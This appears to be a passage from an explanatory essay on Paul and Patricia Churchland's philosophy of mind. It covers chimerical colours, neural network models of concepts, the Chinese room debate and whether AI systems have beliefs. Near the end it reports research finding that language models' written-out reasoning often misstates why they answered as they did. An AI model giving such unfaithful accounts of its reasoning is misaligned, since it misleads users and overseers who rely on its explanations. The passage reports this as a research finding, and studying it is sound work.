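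Paul also suggests that Mary might not be surprised. A trained musician who is told the name of an unusual chord can sometimes work out how it will sound, and then recognise it when someone plays it. Perhaps Mary, having learned to think of her own sensations as patterns of neural firing, could imagine the pattern for red in advance. But the musician has already heard the separate notes, while Mary has never seen any hue. The comparison would fit better if Mary knew the ordinary colours and had to work out an extraordinary one, as Paul later invited his readers to do.

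### Colours that no surface can have

Paul published *Chimerical Colors* in 2005 and reprinted it in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007). He wanted to refute the claim that no physical theory could predict what an experience is like. He used a standard model of colour vision named after Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to short, medium and long wavelengths. Let S, M and L be their levels of activity, from 0 to 100, and let B be the brightness of the surroundings. The cones drive three types of "opponent" cell, each of which rests at 50:

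- Blue–yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
- Green–red = 50 + (L − M)/2
- Black–white = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

A low value stands for the first colour in each pair and a high value for the second. The three values, in this order, form an activation vector. Middle grey is (50, 50, 50) and black is (50, 50, 0). The vectors that ordinary surfaces can produce fill a roughly spindle-shaped region, with white at the top, black at the bottom and the hues around the middle. About a century earlier, Albert Munsell arrived at almost the same shape by arranging colours by how similar they look. Paul proposes that the match is so close because an experience of colour simply is one of these vectors.

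Opponent cells tire when something holds them far from 50. In Paul's example, a red circle first produces (50, 95, 50), but as the viewer stares at it, the middle value sinks to 55. The green–red cells now respond 40 points too low. When the viewer then looks at a grey surface, the cells produce (50, 10, 50) instead of (50, 50, 50), and she sees a green circle, the familiar coloured afterimage.

Suppose she stares at a saturated yellow circle for 20 seconds. Yellow light drives L and M to 100 and leaves S at 0, so the blue–yellow value is 50 + 200/4 − 0 = 100, and the green–red value is 50. Paul puts the black–white value at about 65. Suppose, for illustration, that the blue–yellow cells also tire by 40 points. If she then looks at a black surface, she should get (10, 50, 0) instead of (50, 50, 0). The staring also tires the black–white cells slightly, but the black surface already puts them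 at zero.

No surface could produce that vector in rested eyes. By the third equation, the black–white value can reach 0 only if L, M and S are all 0 and B is 100, and then the other two values must be 50. The theory therefore predicts an experience as dark as black yet distinctly blue. Paul reports that this is what one sees. He also derives a green as bright as white that seems to glow, and an orange more intensely orange than any ordinary surface.

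Some of the predictions are surprisingly detailed. A person can also see the dark blue by staring at white and then looking at a saturated blue. That afterimage should gradually lose its darkness but stay blue, whereas the one produced by yellow should lose its blueness but stay dark. Paul says he tried 280 combinations of ordinary colours and backgrounds and that the model did very well. But he knew what he was supposed to see, and he cautions that neither his reactions nor his readers' are enough reason to believe the theory. He asked psychologists to test people who had not heard of it.

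Even without those tests, Paul has shown that a theory of the brain can yield specific predictions about what an experience will be like, which defeats the sweeping claim he set out to refute. However, the prediction describes the new colour by comparing it with blue and black, which the reader already knows. Mary could do all the arithmetic in her room and still not know what blue looks like. Steven Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, similarly concluded that other research on vision explains some facts about how things look to us, but not why there is any feeling at all. A property dualist who thinks that experience follows brain activity by a law of nature would also predict the blue-black afterimage, so seeing it doesn't support one view over the other.

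Paul anticipates part of this objection, the question of why the vector (50, 100, 50) comes with the look of red and not some other look. He answers that this is like asking why snow always appears with *neige*, which is French for snow. If the experience and the vector are one thing, there is no connection between them to explain. Patricia similarly argues that nobody directly observes that temperature is molecular motion. Scientists accept it because it explains the evidence better than any rival.

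The reply works if the identity is true, but Chalmers thinks we have to show why an identity holds. Someone who understood the word "gene" and knew all about the chemistry of DNA could work out that DNA does what genes do. Chalmers sees no way to work out from facts about neurons that a vector feels like anything. Paul had argued in 1985 that demanding such a derivation is unfair, because even the word "temperature" doesn't appear in the theory of molecular motion. But this doesn't answer Chalmers, who lets us use the everyday concept and asks only that we show how the physical facts satisfy it. The Churchlands can fairly say that their identity would explain a great deal about colour, but they have not shown why it should hold and don't think they need to.

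### What neuroscience has delivered

Neuroscientists have made progress in identifying which brain processes accompany consciousness. Patricia notes that they can tell waking, dreaming and deep sleep apart by patterns of activity across the whole brain, and that many anaesthetics seem to work by disrupting the balance between excitation and inhibition in neural circuits. They have had less success with general theories of consciousness.

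In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two such theories in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed on the predictions in advance. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system form a unified whole. Its supporters expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image.

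The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for varying lengths of time. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation there that integrated information theory requires. Contrary to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of what people saw and generally showed no second burst of activity when the image vanished.

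This is the kind of research Patricia had called for in 1996, when she urged philosophers to let experiments decide. It shows that scientists can test theories of consciousness, and the results weakened both of these. But the experimenters asked which brain activity accompanies seeing something. Chalmers also expects that question to have an answer, so even a result that clearly favored one theory would not have settled his dispute with the Churchlands.

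## Could a machine have a mind, on the Churchlands' view?

The Churchlands think a machine could have a mind if it worked enough like a brain. They doubt that a conventional computer program could have one, because they don't think brains work by applying rules to symbols. Their alternative account of how brains work comes from research on artificial neural networks, the predecessors of today's language models, so it applies to machines at least as directly as to people.

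### Thinking with vectors

In an artificial neural network, simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths, called weights. Many early networks had an input layer, a "hidden" middle layer and an output layer. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. The network thus turns the input layer's activation vector into a second vector in the hidden layer, and then into a third in the output layer.

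Paul Churchland took this to be a model of thought. His former doctoral student Matthew Brown summarises the account in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). On this account, thinking is transforming one vector into another, a concept is a region of a state space, and a network acquires concepts as its weights change.

Suppose a network must distinguish metal from rock by how strongly each echoes at two pitches. Metal returns a strong echo at exactly one pitch, while rock returns a strong echo at both or neither. If 1 means strong and 0 means weak, no weighted sum of the two inputs can separate metal from rock, because any weights that classify a strong echo at either pitch alone as metal will also classify strong echoes at both pitches as metal.

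Two hidden units solve the problem. Each adds the inputs together, but the second then subtracts 1, and neither can go below 0. The output is the first hidden unit's activity minus twice the second's.

| Object | Input | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Metal | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Rock | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Rock | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two metal echoes are opposite inputs, but the hidden layer maps both to the same point in its state space, (1, 0). A noisy metal echo of (0.9, 0.2) maps to the nearby point (1.1, 0.1) and produces an output of 0.9. On Paul's account, the region around (1, 0) is the network's concept of metal.

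A real network has to find such weights by training. Suppose the second hidden unit's output weight starts at −1 instead of −2. The network's output for the rock echo (1, 1) is then 1, when it should be 0. A standard rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of the unit it comes from. With a multiplier of 0.1, the rule changes the two output weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.1, and the output for rock falls from 1 to 0.5. But the output for metal, which was already correct, also falls from 1 to 0.8, so training takes many small corrections over all the examples. A method called backpropagation makes similar corrections to the earlier weights.

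Paul often used a real network of this kind as an illustration. In 1988, R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained it to tell a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from a rock of roughly the same shape. According to the notes to their data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, they had 111 sonar echoes from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. Each echo consisted of 60 numbers giving its energy in different frequency bands. The network had 60 input units, up to 24 hidden units and 2 output units, and it went through the training echoes 300 times.

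With 12 hidden units, the network correctly classified 84.7% of echoes that were not in its training set, compared with 77.1% for a network with no hidden layer. The figure rose to 90.4% when Gorman and Sejnowski chose training and test echoes that covered similar angles. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have heard details that the 60 numbers left out.

Such networks attracted the Churchlands because nobody had to write down what distinguishes a mine from a rock. But giving each new echo the label of the most similar known echo was already 82.7% accurate, so the hidden layer's concepts added little. Sorting echoes into two classes is also far from having a thought such as "the mine is behind the rock".

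### Structured thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pressed this second point in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, out of parts that can change places. But if a network just activates units for John, Mary and loving, it represents both thoughts in the same way. Its designers could give each thought its own unit, but then it would be a coincidence that anyone who can have one thought can have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to process sentence-like symbols, but they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

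The Churchlands regarded handling symbols as one of many skills a network might learn. Today's language models, which are networks called transformers, have learned it. Muller, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski describe transformers in *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (2024). To translate "The cat crossed the street because it was hot" into French, a system has to work out what "it" refers to. A transformer compares the vector for each word with the vectors for all the others and links the ones that match, so "popcorn" has a stronger link to "movie" than to "ribosome". After many layers of this, the vectors contain information about how the words are related.

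Researchers have begun to find out how a model keeps track of facts, such as that Greg lives in Italy. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes work on this by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. The model links "Greg" and "Italy" by giving their vectors shared values in one part of the state space.

The claim that networks cannot handle structured thoughts is therefore no longer plausible. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that this kind of binding just implements symbols. However, no engineer put the symbols there, and the model learned to bind its vectors from examples, much as the Churchlands had suggested it might. But those examples were sentences, which already have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain, so a language model's success does not explain how an animal without language could come to have structured thoughts.

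The structure may also be patchy. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". A thinker with sentence-like beliefs should have done both, although the editing may have caused the failure, rather than the way the model stores what it learns in training.

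### The Chinese room and the luminous room

The Churchlands made their case for brain-like machines in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*, alongside an article by John Searle. Both articles were about classical AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols. Alan Turing had shown that a very simple symbol-handling machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. Supporters of classical AI argued that if some such procedure describes how a person responds to the world, the right program would respond in the same way.

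Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replies that such a program wouldn't understand anything. He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them. People outside pass in Chinese questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker might have given. He doesn't understand any Chinese, and he argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. His argument has three premises: programs are purely formal, or "syntactic"; minds have contents, in that thoughts are about things; and syntax is not enough to produce content. He concludes that running a program is not enough for having a mind.

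In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the Churchlands agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they say that Searle's third premise already assumes nearly all of his conclusion, and that he makes it tempting only by appealing to what we can imagine. They invent a parallel argument against Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black, so the man concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

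He is wrong, because the room is full of waves of the same kind as light. He is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for them to be visible. A magnet that moves up and down once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while our eyes respond to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

Searle answers that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols have none. Computer hardware does have physical effects, but his opponents hold that the hardware doesn't matter. He adds that while he was in the room he could interpret the symbols as chess moves and someone at the window could interpret them as stock-market predictions, and nothing about the symbols would make one interpretation the correct one.

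The luminous room shows that Searle's premise is unproved, not that it is false. The Churchlands themselves write that "perhaps this axiom is true" but that Searle can't know it is. Maxwell could calculate the speed of his waves, and it matched the measured speed of light. Supporters of classical AI had no comparable theory that derives meaning from the manipulation of symbols, and nobody has one now.

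Searle's reply doesn't prove the premise either. A running program makes the machine's physical states cause one another in a particular order. His opponents can say that this causal organisation is what matters, whatever the machine is made of. The chess interpretation would also be hard to maintain if the symbols were connected to cameras and robot arms, because it would no longer fit what the machine was doing.

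Searle thinks his argument applies equally to neural networks. He replaces the room with a gym full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of one unit. The Churchlands reply that no neuron understands English. They also calculate that a fair simulation of a brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, would need the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands would expect such a system to think if someone did assemble it, though they admit that their theory of the brain might be wrong.

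Searle's better point is that an ordinary serial computer can perform any computation that a parallel network can. The Churchlands say his argument doesn't apply to networks, because networks don't work by following rules for manipulating symbols. But when a network runs on a digital computer, as most did in 1990, the computer follows such rules at every step. The Churchlands can still reject the argument because its third premise is unproved, but that is equally a reason to reject it when it is applied to classical programs.

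Their own doubts about classical programs came from the programs' poor performance. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet in the 1980s computers took far longer than animals to recognise objects. The Churchlands put this down to the brain's design. The brain handles millions of signals at once, its neurons respond by degrees, and many of its connections loop back, so its activity partly depends on its earlier state. They saw no reason why a machine made of other materials couldn't share these features. As evidence they cited Carver Mead's electronic retina and cochlea, which used none of the brain's chemicals but produced outputs that closely resembled those of the real organs.

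The Churchlands were right about which approach would perform better, since the leading AI systems are now trained networks. But those systems are less like brains than the Churchlands had in mind. Muller and colleagues explain that the original transformer lacked the looping connections of earlier language networks. The Churchlands also would not accept good performance as proof of a mind. Like Searle, they rejected Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. They thought it also mattered how the machine produced its answers.

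### Patricia Churchland on AI since 2020

Patricia has been more cautious in recent years. Ben Dickson interviewed her for *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* (TechTalks, 2020). In a book published the year before, she had defined conscience as a person's judgement about right and wrong, which usually reflects the standards of a group the person feels attached to. She traces that attachment to the way mammals care for their young. Evolution adapted the brain's pleasure and pain system, which had served the animal's own survival, so that looking after others also became rewarding.

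Dickson asked whether a machine would need physical experience to develop a conscience. Patricia Churchland said that feelings of reward are essential to how animals learn, but may not be for artificial networks: "We just don't know." A network can produce complicated results without "wet stuff" such as proteins and membranes, and she didn't know what else it could do without. She thought engineers might have to build in something like emotions, and expected them to try things and see what worked.

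Patricia Churchland's definition of conscience suggests a stricter answer than the one she gave. If conscience involves feeling attached to a group, a system that only judges right and wrong accurately doesn't have one, though she didn't draw that conclusion in the interview.

She returned to the subject in her 2024 autobiography. In the 1980s Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had built NetTalk, a network of about 300 units that learned overnight to read text aloud. She and Sejnowski suspected that a colossal version could do far more, and Churchland says large language models have proved them right. But she thinks AI systems learn in a much simpler way than brains do, and points out that they have no motivations or emotions and don't look for food or care for offspring. She thinks that intelligence evolved to control movement, and that the calculations that let a dog catch a ball are still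 profoundly difficult to understand. She leaves open whether AI differs from a rat's intelligence in kind or only in degree.

Her 2024 paper with Lyle Muller and Sejnowski is about brains, not machine minds. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once, whereas a brain receives words and glimpses one after another. Muller and colleagues suggest that waves of activity crossing the cortex keep earlier inputs available. When a spot of light appears, a wave spreads out from the matching point in the visual cortex. The wave's centre shows where the light was, and its size shows how long ago it appeared. The pattern at any moment would then hold a record of the recent past, which later processing could use much as a transformer uses earlier words. They propose testing this by trying to use an animal's present brain activity to reconstruct what it saw earlier.

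*Closer To Truth* adds nothing on what the Churchlands think about AI. Its Landscape entry on their eliminative materialism doesn't discuss whether an AI system could be conscious. The closest it comes is Michael Graziano's comparison of consciousness to the illusion that a computer interface creates for its user, but that comparison is about human minds. The series also has an interview about conscious machines, *Terrence Sejnowski on AI*, but Sejnowski gives only his own views there.

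### Does an AI system believe or want anything?

If Paul was right in 1981 that there may be no such things as beliefs, then AI systems may have no beliefs, but humans may have none either. Eliminative materialism therefore doesn't support the claim that humans really believe things while AI systems only seem to. An eliminativist would ask what a system's state space represents, how accurately it does so, and how the system's activity leads to its behavior, rather than whether the system has beliefs.

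Brown makes a similar argument about language models in the Blog of the APA. He says that people who deny that these models reason often assume that reasoning is an orderly series of sentences. If Paul is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors, and a model's state space is its picture of the world. Brown adds that this picture is second-hand, because the model gets it from language, which Paul thought was a poor way to represent things. He presents this as what Paul "might" say, and quotes nothing by Paul about language models.

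The argument is incomplete, because the sonar network also transforms vectors, and few people would say that it reasons. Paul could answer that reasoning comes in degrees. But then we need to know how much a language model reasons, and we can't infer that from the fact that it transforms vectors.

Philosophers who keep the ordinary concepts of belief and desire often reach a more definite answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires according to most theories of what those are. Some of these theories define belief as a disposition to act and reason in certain ways, and others as whatever best makes sense of someone's behaviour. Language agents might not qualify under Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, which also requires a disposition to have certain experiences.

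Chalmers wants to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, the states that Paul proposed to eliminate. He argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether it treats a statement as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list these states as they occur. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

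He cites the Churchlands' complaint that belief and desire are crude terms, and accepts that researchers may have to refine them or replace them with more precise ones. His "generalised" attitudes include a mouse's map-like sense of where it is, and even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. But he thinks we will always need something like goals and models of the world to explain what people or AI systems do. The changes he allows for are closer to those Patricia described in 2015 than to those Paul imagined in 1981.

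Some evidence favours Chalmers. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activation vectors. When they altered a vector so that it represented a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. So a statement such as "there is a black piece on e4" can describe something that guides a network's behaviour, even though nothing in the network looks like a sentence.

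Other results suggest that such statements leave a lot out. In 2024 Anthropic researchers broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, into 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge but could also respond to other bridges. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning people could recognise. Language models can also write out their reasoning, which looks like a record of their thinking, but Miles Turpin and colleagues found that these accounts often misstate why the model gave its answer. Paul had warned that human introspection can mislead us too.

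Researchers have had more success finding what a system represents as true than finding its goals. Patricia might welcome the search for goals, since she said in 2015 that the notion of a goal was unlikely to change much. But having a goal in Chalmers's broad sense may not amount to wanting something, because a thermostat has one too. In 2024, Patricia also listed motivations among the things AI systems lack.
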